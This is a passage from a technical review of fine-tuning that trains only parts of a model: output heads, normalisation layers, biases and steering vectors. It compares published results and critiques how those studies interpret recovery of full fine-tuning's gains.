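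Part of the maths gain, from 53% to 62%, probably comes from a change of style that gives the old computation better text to work on. The backbone gives the same hidden states for the same text, but a model's earlier words become part of its input as it writes an answer, and a new head changes those words. In one of the paper's examples, the base model adds up three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new head, it opens with "To find the total cost", works out each item separately, and gets all three products right, though it then adds $204, $160 and $330 to $894, which is $200 too much. The frozen backbone did the multiplication because the new head had led it into a step-by-step layout.

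Full recovery on harmful requests shows that the base model's hidden states already separated harmful requests from harmless ones well enough for a linear head to act on the difference. It doesn't show that Meta's fine-tuning worked through the head. Different updates can give the same output, as in the two-parameter model, and the chat model's hidden states may have changed a great deal.

The gap is much larger on other tasks. *Large Decision Models* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-9B to choose among lettered options. A head-only version trains just the 26 output rows for the letters, which hold about 106,000 parameters, compared with 40 million for a low-rank adapter. It recovers little of the adapter's gain, and its validation accuracy levelled off near 72.8% across all 120 settings. The new rows mostly corrected the scale of the scores. On the transfer tests, the average gap between confidence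 and accuracy fell from 17.1 points to between 3 and 4. But temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all scores by one well-chosen constant, brought the untuned model's gap to 6.5 and the head-trained model's to 6.2, so the trained rows had added almost nothing beyond that constant. The paper attributes the head-only version's limited gain to the frozen features. The CLIP result shows that this goes a little too far, and the paper itself lists the lack of a nonlinear head as a caveat.

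*Narratives to Numbers* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with training the head alone on text about economic policy uncertainty. Longformer, a model built for long documents, reached an AUC of 84.96 with full fine-tuning and 67.79 with the head alone. A new classification head has no pretrained score to use as a baseline, but measured from chance (50), training the head alone recovered 51% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Head-only performance peaked at 128 to 256 tokens of input and then declined, while the fully trained model kept improving with more text. When BERT, a smaller and older model, was given only titles and tested on texts from a different period, training the head alone did no better than chance (49.81, against 73.79 after full fine-tuning).

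Researchers can also retrain the head after full training to find out what the backbone has learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this for classifiers that had learned to rely on a shortcut. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and a normally trained classifier does badly on the exceptions. They replaced its head with one fitted on a small held-out set containing equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The lowest accuracy on any combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a hair-colour task, where the classifier does badly on blond men for a similar reason, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels, scored 91.4% and 88.9% on the two tasks. The backbone had learned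 features of the bird as well as the background, but the original head had given the background too much weight.

Head retraining has limits. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs judged by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of the cases where the two conflicted. Retraining its head on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%, so retraining the head closed 21% of the gap. On language tasks, head retraining fell three points short of group DRO on one benchmark and matched it on another. Later work has mostly built on the 2022 result. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up by Izmailov and others, in which features from ordinary training were about as good as those from group DRO, and another by Qiu and others that removed the need for a balanced set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*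 (2025) states the premise that all these methods share, which is that ordinary training learns both the right features and the spurious ones and goes wrong mainly in how the last layer weighs them.

### Tied embeddings and the final normalisation

The discussion so far assumes that the output head is a separate matrix. In many models, including GPT-2, the head and the token embedding share one matrix, as Press and Wolf proposed in 2017. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie the two, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that don't.

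Training a tied head also trains the embedding, so every hidden state can change. Even tokens that don't occur in the fine-tuning data are affected, because the loss changes the row of every token with nonzero probability. The shared matrix receives gradient from its use at both the input and the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that about 70% came from the output side early in pretraining, though the split may differ in fine-tuning. Blocking the input-side gradient would not keep the backbone frozen, since the output-side gradient would still change the embeddings that the first layer receives.

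The remedy is to give the model a second copy of the matrix and train only the copy at the output. Adding a separate ΔW there, as Chen and colleagues did, has the same effect. Without either step, training the output head of a tied model also changes the input embeddings, so the experiment cannot show that the hidden states stayed fixed.

The final normalisation layer is a milder case. It multiplies each coordinate n(i) of the normalised vector by a learned gain g(i) before the head sees it, so the score of token v is

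Σ w(v, i) · g(i) · n(i)

Changing g(i) to g′(i) has the same effect on the scores as multiplying column i of the head by g′(i)/g(i), provided g(i) isn't zero. Training the final gain is thus a restricted head update in which all tokens share the same rescaling of each coordinate. In LayerNorm, the learned bias adds a constant to each token's score. Training the gain or bias changes only hidden states read after this layer, even in a tied model. A researcher who trains the head and the final gain, then plots the vectors that the HuggingFace code returns, will see a representational change only at the last layer.

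### Swapping heads without training

The head swap described in the opening section isolates the head after both it and the hidden states have changed. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, developed this for checkpoints of a single pretraining run. If h is the last hidden state and w(v) a token's row, the change in the token's score between two checkpoints is

Δscore(v) = Δh · w(v) + h · Δw(v) + Δh · Δw(v)

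The three terms are the contributions of the hidden state, the head, and the two changing together, as in the expansion of the two-parameter model. Decoding checkpoint t's hidden state with checkpoint s's head holds h fixed and leaves only the middle term, the head's contribution.

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When the final checkpoint's head is applied to the same early hidden state, "are" gets the higher probability. Over a set of such sentences, using the final head raises the early checkpoint's accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. This could mean that the early hidden states already contained the grammatical information and the early head had not yet learned to use it. To test this, He and colleagues rotated the final head so that its rows matched those of the early head as closely as possible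 before applying it, and accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the rows' positions relative to one another, so that arrangement alone could not have produced the gain.

He and colleagues have better evidence elsewhere that the head lags behind the hidden states. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the head from step 1,000 to hidden states from step 256 lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats, and in every language a later head still did best after alignment. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a linear probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's own head and every intermediate head were at chance. They also trained four models of 31 million parameters. When the head's learning rate was a quarter of normal, the gap between what a probe could decode and what the model's output reflected took about twice as long to close, though the final losses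 differed by at most 0.06 nats.

These are pretraining results, and the lag occurs mainly early in training. Later, each hidden state decodes best through its own head or a neighbouring one. Fine-tuning usually starts from a finished model, so the head term may well be small there. Nief and colleagues' grafting results offer some support, since they followed the same pattern with either the pretrained or the fine-tuned output head. The swap takes one matrix multiplication per hidden state, so it would be easy to report for any fine-tuned model.

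### Reusing features and distorting them

Two older studies explain why fine-tuning can change a backbone much more in some runs than in others. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied MAML, which trains a network's starting weights on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few gradient steps. They tested whether those steps rebuild the network's features or reuse them. After normal MAML training, they froze all four convolutional layers and let only the head adapt to new image classes. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When the whole network adapted, similarity scores comparing each layer before and after were above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the head, which had to change because each task reassigned the classes to the outputs. Similarity was slightly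 lower in the third and fourth layers, which Raghu and colleagues attributed to small changes in the first two layers compounding in later ones.

A simplified method that adapts only the head, in both training and testing, did about as well as MAML. But MAML optimises the starting weights for adapting in a few steps, which ordinary pretraining does not do. The results with Longformer and Qwen3.5-9B show that features from ordinary pretraining aren't always good enough when only the head is trained.

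Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared head-only training with full fine-tuning on ten image benchmarks, using test data both like and unlike the training data. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the familiar data, against 83% for head-only training, but only 59% on the unfamiliar data, against 66%. They explain this using a linear model with output vᵀBx, where B computes the features and v is the head. The gradient with respect to B is zero in every direction perpendicular to the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves other inputs' features as they were. Meanwhile, the head adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

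The size of this distortion depends on the head. A randomly initialised head makes large errors at first, and their gradients flow into the backbone. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was 10 points higher on unfamiliar data and 1 point higher on familiar data. Some of the representational change in a fully fine-tuned classifier therefore comes from the head's random initialisation and has little to do with the task. A study that compares restricted with full training has to start both from the same head, or it will attribute this difference to the wrong parameters. The problem should be smaller for language models that keep their pretrained head.

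The frozen backbone's advantage disappeared when the pretrained features were weaker or when the unfamiliar data closely resembled the training data.

### Fast loss of behaviour, slow loss of representation

Full fine-tuning can at first behave as if the features were fixed. Luo and colleagues found that their models lost a behaviour long before they lost the representation behind it. Their experiment uses the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that generates 16-token sequences as four-level trees. At every level, each of 24 symbols can expand into any of m pairs of lower-level symbols, where m is 6, 8 or 10. Pairs that come from the same symbol are synonyms. Luo and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers of 12.6 million parameters on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of each symbol's expansions.

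They tracked the behaviour by counting how often the model's own sequences used a deleted expansion, which was half the time at the start. To track the representation, they took a context, replaced one kept expansion with a deleted synonym, and compared the two hidden states after the final normalisation:

q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)

Here d is the width of the hidden state, ĥ is the hidden state with each coordinate standardised, and R makes the replacement. A q near 1 means the model still treats the deleted expansion as a synonym. The deleted expansions quickly disappeared from the model's output at every level, but q stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During those extra steps, the model could still use deleted expansions in the context to predict what came next.

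The strongest evidence that the two processes have different causes is that they depend differently on the learning rate η. The optimiser, Adam, scales each update to a size of roughly η. If successive updates to a parameter point the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, it moves about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Across the three learning rates Luo and colleagues tried, the curves for behaviour coincided under the 1/η scaling and those for representation under the 1/η² scaling. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes the behaviour disappear in a third as many steps and the representation in a ninth as many.

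Two further tests are consistent with this account. In the first, the loss ignored any wrong token that was already far behind the leading one. This stopped further suppression, but the representation decayed just as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules did not cause the decay. In the second, a constant pull kept the parameters near their pretrained values, which is a soft form of freezing. Suppression was just as fast, and when the pull was strong enough, the representations survived for the whole run.

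To explain the fast phase, Luo and colleagues analyse a linear head on fixed features. If the features for different contexts are perpendicular, the first training step changes the scores for each context in proportion to the context's frequency times the difference between the new and old next-token probabilities. In this grammar, that difference shrinks with the level ℓ of the rule roughly as k^(−ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept. This matches the observation that the lowest-level rules disappeared first and that the time a rule took to disappear grew as k^(ℓ/2).

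Every parameter was trainable in all of Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, so this was not a head-only experiment. Their models also tie the head to the input embedding, so even the head's own update changed the first layer. To test how far the fixed-feature account holds, they replaced the transformer with its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights. The approximation got the timing right only for the lowest level. At higher levels it was slower than the real model, so changes in the features must have contributed to the suppression even in the fast phase. They describe the success of their scaling rule at those levels as an open problem.

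The measure q is also limited because it compares two inputs in the same checkpoint and never compares the checkpoint with the pretrained model. If fine-tuning had moved both hidden states together, q would have stayed near 1.

They repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a transformer of about 34 million parameters on documents in which each sentence was randomly English or French, then continued training it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after that, judging by how well it distinguished real sentences from shuffled ones. Resuming bilingual training by step 100 restored French almost immediately, but when it resumed at step 1,000 or later, the model needed nearly as much training as one that had never seen French. English and Turkish gave similar results. The gap is narrower than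 in the grammar experiment, and they varied the learning rate only in that experiment, so the noise explanation remains untested for real text. They found the separation "in limited cases" in two Qwen coding models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### Freezing some of the layers

Between the head alone and the whole model lie the many ways of freezing some layers and training others. Where the frozen layers sit makes a great difference. If the embedding and the first ten layers are frozen, the hidden states up to the output of layer 10 are exactly those of the pretrained model, whatever happens above. All representational change must begin at layer 11. If the first ten layers are trainable and the rest frozen, every layer can show change. The upper layers apply their old weights to new inputs, so everything that changes there is inherited. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical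 Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, write the extreme case, with only the first of n layers trained, as

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁′(x)) …)

where only f₁′ differs from the original network.

One study trained a single block of an image network at a time, on small amounts of data that differed from the original in a known way. When the new images were blurred or noisy, training the first block worked best and beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points. When the classes contained new kinds of object, a middle block worked best. When only the relation between features and labels had changed, the last layer worked best. One test renumbered the ten classes, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. A head can solve that exactly by reversing the order of its rows.

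Two of their real datasets show how far the best location can move. One contains tissue images from different hospitals and the other satellite photographs from different regions:

| Trainable part | Hospital images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three layers | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
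| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |

The pretrained model and the architecture are the same in both columns. Training the embedding recovers 154% of full fine-tuning's gain on the hospital images and 15% on the satellite images. The results for the last layers vary by several points between runs. Like any training test, this one shows which layers can adapt to a particular change in the data. In these cases, full fine-tuning clearly did not make the best use of those layers. Lee and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's disadvantage to the small datasets, and on the noisy images the gap narrowed as they added data.

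Kumar and colleagues found that freezing the backbone helps, while Lee and colleagues found that training its earliest layers helps most on some data. The difference can be explained by whether the pretrained features still work on the new inputs. Kumar's theory assumes that they do. Blurring an image, however, breaks the earliest features, and retraining the layers that produce them lets all the later layers work as before.

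Freezing by type of component gives weaker guarantees, because some trainable parameters always remain below the frozen ones. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and measured the effect on its older abilities. Full fine-tuning lowered its worst score on three multiple-choice tests from 0.577 to 0.263, which is about chance. With all attention weights frozen, the score fell only to 0.356, preserving 30% of the ability that full fine-tuning removed. Freezing a random 35% of the feed-forward weights as well raised the score to 0.426 (52% preserved), and choosing instead the 35% that his formula predicted would disturb the outputs most raised it to 0.502 (76%). Which weights are frozen therefore matters about as much as how many. The model learned about 99% of the new facts in every case.

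### Freezing and forgetting

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, argues that the frozen backbone is the main reason why low-rank adapters forget so little. He trained BERT on four language tasks in a row and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task had dropped by the end. The average drop was 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA, over five runs of each. To separate the effect of freezing from that of low rank, he then froze more and more of the model:

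| Trainable part | Share frozen | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Last layer | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| Last layer without its attention | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Classifier only | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA on all layers | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Forgetting drops sharply when about 95% of the parameters are frozen, and classifier-only training comes close to LoRA without a low-rank adapter. This supports Pandey's argument, but 95% isn't necessarily a threshold. The step from 93.0% to 95.1% freezes the last layer's attention, so the drop may depend on which parameters are frozen as well as how many. Pandey's "classifier only" row also has 592,000 trainable parameters, the size of BERT's pooling layer plus a two-class head, so it trains the pooling layer as well as the output head.

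The more serious problem is that LoRA learned much less. Final average accuracy was 59.5% for LoRA and 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting on the first three tasks gives the average just after each task was learned, which was about 60% for LoRA and 79% for full fine-tuning. Always choosing the more common answer in each of the four validation sets would also score about 60%, so LoRA had very little to forget. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's accuracy on one of them, MRPC, dropped by 36 to 38 points. Always giving the more common answer on MRPC scores 68% and always giving the other scores 32%, so switching from one to the other would lower accuracy by 36 points.

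Both methods used the same learning rate, 0.00002, which may have been too low for LoRA. The forgetting figures don't show whether a model kept old knowledge or never acquired it, and Pandey gives no accuracies for the freezing runs.

He also compared GPT-2's hidden representations across tasks by averaging each task's hidden states into a centroid and computing the cosine similarity between centroids. With only the head trainable, the similarity was 0.9982. Two schedules that gradually unfroze more layers gave 0.9943 and 0.9911, and full fine-tuning gave 0.8542. He interprets the lower similarity as the erosion of a feature scaffold that the tasks share.

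These numbers compare tasks with each other, not the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. Fine-tuning could move every hidden state a long way while the centroids stayed close together. The head-only value is still a baseline, because a frozen backbone keeps the pretrained hidden states. The fall from 0.9982 to 0.8542 therefore means that the backbone changed in a way that separated the tasks. The size of the separation is less certain. In two other GPT-2 experiments in the same paper, full fine-tuning gave 0.8935 and, averaged over eight runs, 0.9897, which is barely below LoRA's 0.9973. Separating the tasks isn't obviously harmful, because a model that has to treat two tasks differently may need to represent them differently. In the four-task experiment that gave 0.8935, full fine-tuning also had a higher mean accuracy than the frozen backbone, 0.701 against 0.671.

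## Training only normalisation layers and biases

Training the normalisation layers, unlike training a separate output head, can change nearly every hidden state. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) reports that these layers hold only about 120,000 of the 1.7 billion parameters in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, or 0.007%. Several experiments have nearly matched the results of full fine-tuning by training only parameters of this kind. The researchers concluded that these parameters are the key to fine-tuning and that fine-tuning mostly exposes what a pretrained model already knows, but their experiments do not fully support either conclusion.

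### What a gain and a shift can do

For a vector x, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x's coordinates, g is the learned gain and b is the learned bias, or shift. RMSNorm has only a gain:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

Training the gain can stretch a coordinate, shrink it, delete it or flip its sign. Training the shift moves a coordinate by the same amount for every input. As Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos point out in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023), neither combines one coordinate with another. That is left to the next weight matrix W, which stays frozen. If n is the normalised vector before the gain, the matrix produces

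W(g ⊙ n + b) = (W · diag(g)) n + Wb

where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gain has the same effect as multiplying column i of W by g(i), and the shift has the same effect as adding a constant vector, Wb, to the output.

LayerNorm normalises x = (5, 1) to n = (1, −1). With a gain of (1, 1) and no shift, a weight matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) then gives the output (−1, 4). If fine-tuning changes the gain to (2, 0.5), the input to W becomes (2, −0.5) and the output becomes (1, 6.5). Leaving the gain at (1, 1) and replacing W with the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (6, −0.5) gives the same output for every x, so training the two gain values has the same effect here as changing all four weights in W.

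In an attention block, the query, key and value matrices all receive the same normalised vector, so each gain scales the same column in all three. At a width of 4,096, with square matrices, 4,096 gains scale about 50 million weights. A gain can change a column's length or sign but can't otherwise change its direction. The resulting weight update can still have full rank. For example, a 2×2 update with rows (1, −1) and (3, 0.5) has full rank because the rows are not multiples of each other.

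### One change, two descriptions

Suppose that two models differ only in their gains. Someone multiplies each model's gains into the matrices that follow and sets all the gains to 1. Both models compute exactly what they did before, with the same residual stream at every layer. But their normalisation layers are now identical, and the whole difference lies in the attention and feed-forward matrices. Grafting the normalisation layers would recover 100% of the change in the first version and 0% in the second. The reverse is possible too: one can divide each column by its length and move that length into the gain, so that part of an ordinary weight update becomes an update to the normalisation layers. "The change is in the norm layers" is therefore partly a description of how someone chose to write the model down. (The same identity made the final gain part of the output head.)

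Training results are less arbitrary, because the optimiser's updates depend on how the model is parameterised. At a learning rate of 0.001, an Adam step changes a gain of 1, and with it a whole column of weights, by about 0.1%, but it changes a single weight of 0.02 by 5%. Norm-only training does limit how a model can change, but the limit is on the effective update to the attention and feed-forward matrices.

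BERT is a partial exception because it normalises after each block, computing LayerNorm(x + F(x)). The result goes both into the next block's matrices and along the residual stream. Those matrices can absorb the gain on the first path, but the residual path has no matrix that can. BERT's gains can therefore rescale the residual stream, so results from BERT may not carry over to Llama or Qwen.

### How a small change spreads

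Changing a gain alters what its block adds to the residual stream, and so changes the input to every later layer. Some steps amplify the change. For example, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so raising every gain before an attention block by 10% raises the scores by 21% (if the block has no biases) and concentrates the attention on fewer positions. The next normalisation layer divides by the spread of the whole vector, so a large change in one coordinate rescales all the others.

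Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed a very simple change through a model. They trained a steering vector, a constant vector added to the hidden state after one layer at every position, to improve the model's mathematics, with everything else frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change one layer later still pointed almost the same way for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. It then came to depend more on the token, although the cosine stayed above 0.3. By that stage the change was nearly perpendicular to the vectors they obtained by training at the later layers directly. The frozen layers had turned a constant shift into something that varied with the input. (CKA would miss the shift at the layer where it enters.)

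### Training only BERT's biases

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) introduced BitFit, the best-known bias-only method. It trains a new classification layer and every additive bias in the model, including the shifts in the normalisation layers, but leaves those layers' gains frozen. They tested it on GLUE, a standard collection of English sentence tasks. The table gives average scores for BERT-base and the recovery calculated from them, relative to a model with a frozen encoder.

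| Trainable part of the encoder | Share of parameters | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.1 | 0% |
| Query biases | 0.01% | 76.6 | 72% |
| Random single weights | 0.09% | 78.5 | 81% |
| Random rows and columns | 0.09% | 79.5 | 86% |
| Query biases and the wider feed-forward biases | 0.04% | 81.1 | 94% |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 | 100% |
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 | 100% |

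Training the biases works better than training random weights, and training half of the biases works better than training twice as many random weights. But training a random 0.09% of the model already recovers 81% of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't depend on which parameters are trained. Looking at only the last two rows would make the biases seem far more important than they are.

The key biases did not change during training because they get no gradient. Adding a constant b to every key adds the same amount, q·b, to all of a query's attention scores, and this doesn't change the weights that the softmax computes from those scores. The query biases and the wider feed-forward biases changed most.

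How closely BitFit matches full fine-tuning also depends on the amount of data. With BERT-large, BitFit scored 73.2 against full fine-tuning's 71.9 on a task with 2,500 training examples, but 85.4 against 87.5 on one with 364,000. BitFit also did better than full fine-tuning on small subsets of a question-answering dataset and worse on large ones. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take their results to support the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining. The trend with data size suggests a limit to that view, since full fine-tuning evidently learned something from the extra examples that training only the biases could not capture.

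### BERT's output LayerNorm

ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, began with the fully fine-tuned model and asked which of its components had changed most. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the GLUE tasks and computed, for each component with n parameters,

D = (1/n) · Σ |fine-tuned value − pretrained value|

On most tasks the output LayerNorm, which follows the feed-forward block in each layer, had the largest D. D corrects for how many parameters a component has but not for how large they are. For example, a gain near 1 that moves by 0.001 has a higher D than a weight of 0.02 that moves by 0.0005, even though the gain has changed by 0.1% and the weight by 2.5%.

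They then trained only the output LayerNorms and a new classification head, a total of 51,202 parameters, of which 2,050 belong to the head. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.5 over the nine validation scores, BitFit 84.2, the output LayerNorms 83.7 and an equally large random set of parameters 80.0. The random set did slightly better than the LayerNorms (83.9 against 83.6) at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but was 13 points behind on a small inference task.

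ValizadehAslani and Liang found no statistically significant difference between LayerNorm and BitFit. But their test treats the scores as two unpaired groups, so large differences between tasks hide small differences between methods. LayerNorm scored lower in 15 of 18 task-by-task comparisons across the validation and test sets. The two methods also overlap, because half of the parameters in the output LayerNorms are shifts, which BitFit trains too.

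They also ranked the components by Fisher information, the average squared gradient of each parameter before fine-tuning. The output LayerNorm again ranked highest. Its shifts had more Fisher information than its gains, and the last layers had more than the first. Training only the highest-ranked 20% of the LayerNorm parameters lowered performance only slightly on some tasks and improved it on others. A subset chosen using the other tasks also worked well, so the useful parameters were not specific to the task. LayerNorm gradients are large partly because each gain receives gradient from every downstream computation that uses its coordinate.

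These results do not show what the LayerNorm update does inside the fully fine-tuned model. Finding out would require grafting or reversion, which can give a different result from training the same parameters alone. When Panigrahi and colleagues grafted biases, the result was poor, although training biases alone had worked well.

### One normalisation layer at a time

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning via Simple Parameter-Efficient Modification*, compared individual normalisation layers in CLIP. Their method trains some of the biases in CLIP's text encoder and all of the LayerNorms in its image encoder. With four training images per class, it averaged 77.18% accuracy over 11 datasets. Without the LayerNorms it averaged 75.94%, which makes it possible to express the other results as shares of what the LayerNorms add:

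| Trainable LayerNorms | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.94% | 0% |
| First only | 76.22% | 23% |
| Twelfth only | 74.93% | −81% |
| Last only | 75.06% | −71% |
| Six that changed most | 77.03% | 88% |
| All | 77.18% | 100% |

The first LayerNorm comes directly after the layer that turns image patches into vectors, so it affects everything after it. It also changed far more than the others, and the study concludes that layers that change more matter more for adaptation. The results for the first layer and the six most changed layers fit this conclusion. But training only the twelfth or the last LayerNorm did worse than training none, which a simple ranking by importance doesn't explain. The results also span little more than two points.

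The same paper illustrates how much damage training a few parameters can do. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy averaged 69.3% on one half of each dataset's classes and 74.2% on the other half. Training all the biases, about 170,000 parameters, on the first half raised accuracy there to 84.2% but lowered it to 64.4% on the other half. Training just 6,100 biases in the text encoder still lowered accuracy on the unseen classes by 6.6 points.

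Recent norm-only work is mainly on vision models. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (Tan, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the size of the LayerNorm update reflects how far the new data differ from the old, and that LayerNorm captures this difference without encoding task-specific knowledge. The first claim may hold as a rough approximation, which is how the paper presents it. The second is hard to accept in general, because changing a gain has the same effect as changing the weights applied to the layer's output. The paper also proposes multiplying the trained gains by a constant to correct for unrepresentative training data. In small simulations this raised accuracy in 1,326 of 1,815 cases, by 2.4 points on average, but the constant for each case was chosen to give the highest accuracy, which favours the method.

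Few recent experiments seem to train only the normalisation layers of large language models. *Dr. Post-Training* freezes these layers whenever it uses low-rank adapters. Reinforcement learning leaves them almost unchanged even when every parameter is trainable.

### Bias vectors for reasoning

Bias-only training has had a livelier time. Many current models have few bias terms or none, so researchers add new ones that start at zero. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one steering vector after every layer and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and training makes the ones with the correct final answer more likely. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors amount to 0.0016% of the parameters. The published abstract says that they match the accuracy of full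 training. An earlier version of the paper gives these accuracies for training and testing on a set of competition problems called MATH:

| Model | Untrained | Full training | Steering vectors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

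Recovery is high but incomplete, and the two lowest starting scores inflate it. An answer counted only if it was correct and inside a LaTeX box, so a model that starts near zero may gain a lot just by learning the format.

In the single-layer experiments in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap to full training. No layers follow it, so it can act only through the output head. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the untrained model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Chen and colleagues' new head for Llama 2 had helped with maths in much the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely but helped much less.

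Vectors added at earlier layers affect more than the opening of an answer. The vector added before Qwen's final layer produced a larger gain than the last-layer vector, and over half of that gain remained when the vector was added after the attention block instead. The part of its effect that goes through attention is easy to trace. Attention weights sum to 1, so a constant added to every value vector comes out unchanged whatever the model attends to. No single-layer vector matched training vectors at all layers when the model sampled its answers, although several did when the model always took the most likely token.

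In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) provide the most informative comparison with full training because they varied the reward. They trained one bias vector for each of 28 feed-forward blocks, a total of 100,352 parameters. They rewarded solutions for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers in one version and for matching the true answer in the other.

| Model and reward | Untrained | Full training | Biases only | Recovery |
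|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | 45.9% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, true answers | 45.9% | 87.9% | 75.5% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote | 56.0% | 83.8% | 79.5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true answers | 56.0% | 85.1% | 77.3% | 73% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, recovery drops from 99% to 70% when the reward uses the true answers, because full training then scores much higher while training only the biases scores about the same. The near-perfect match in the first row therefore reflects the weak reward as much as the biases.

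The comparison used the same 500 problems for training and testing. Full training may therefore have memorised some of the true answers, which 100,000 biases have less room to do. The biases learned something general, since training them raised Qwen2.5-7B from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other problems. That test didn't include full training, so it doesn't show how much of full training's lead would remain on new problems.

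Vakada and colleagues also offer an account of why some small sets of parameters train well and others don't. If P is the projection onto the trainable parameters and ∇J the gradient of the reward objective J, a sufficiently small gradient step of size η improves J by at least

(η/2) · ‖P∇J‖²

The bound depends on how much of the gradient falls on the trainable parameters, not on how many there are. This was tested by training the bias vector of one layer at a time, for nine layers. Each vector had 3,584 parameters, but their squared gradients differed by orders of magnitude, and ranking the vectors by squared gradient gave nearly the same order as ranking them by final accuracy (rank correlation 0.92). Nine points from one kind of parameter is a small sample, and the bound covers only a single step.

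### Rescaling random features

Sinii and colleagues interpret their results the same way Ben-Zaken and colleagues interpreted theirs. Their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, so they take its success to mean that the model had the reasoning skills before training. This assumption is the weak point, because gains and shifts can build quite a lot out of features that contain no knowledge.

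In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) studied image classifiers with no pretraining. BatchNorm normalises each feature by its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, then applies a gain and a shift. They trained only the gains and shifts, and froze all the other weights, including the output layer, at their random starting values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 trainable parameters, compared with 93.3% when all parameters were trained and 10% for guessing. An 866-layer network reached 82%. Training two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of the gain and shift lowered accuracy by 17 to 21 points, and between 8 and 16 such weights per feature were needed to match the gain and shift.

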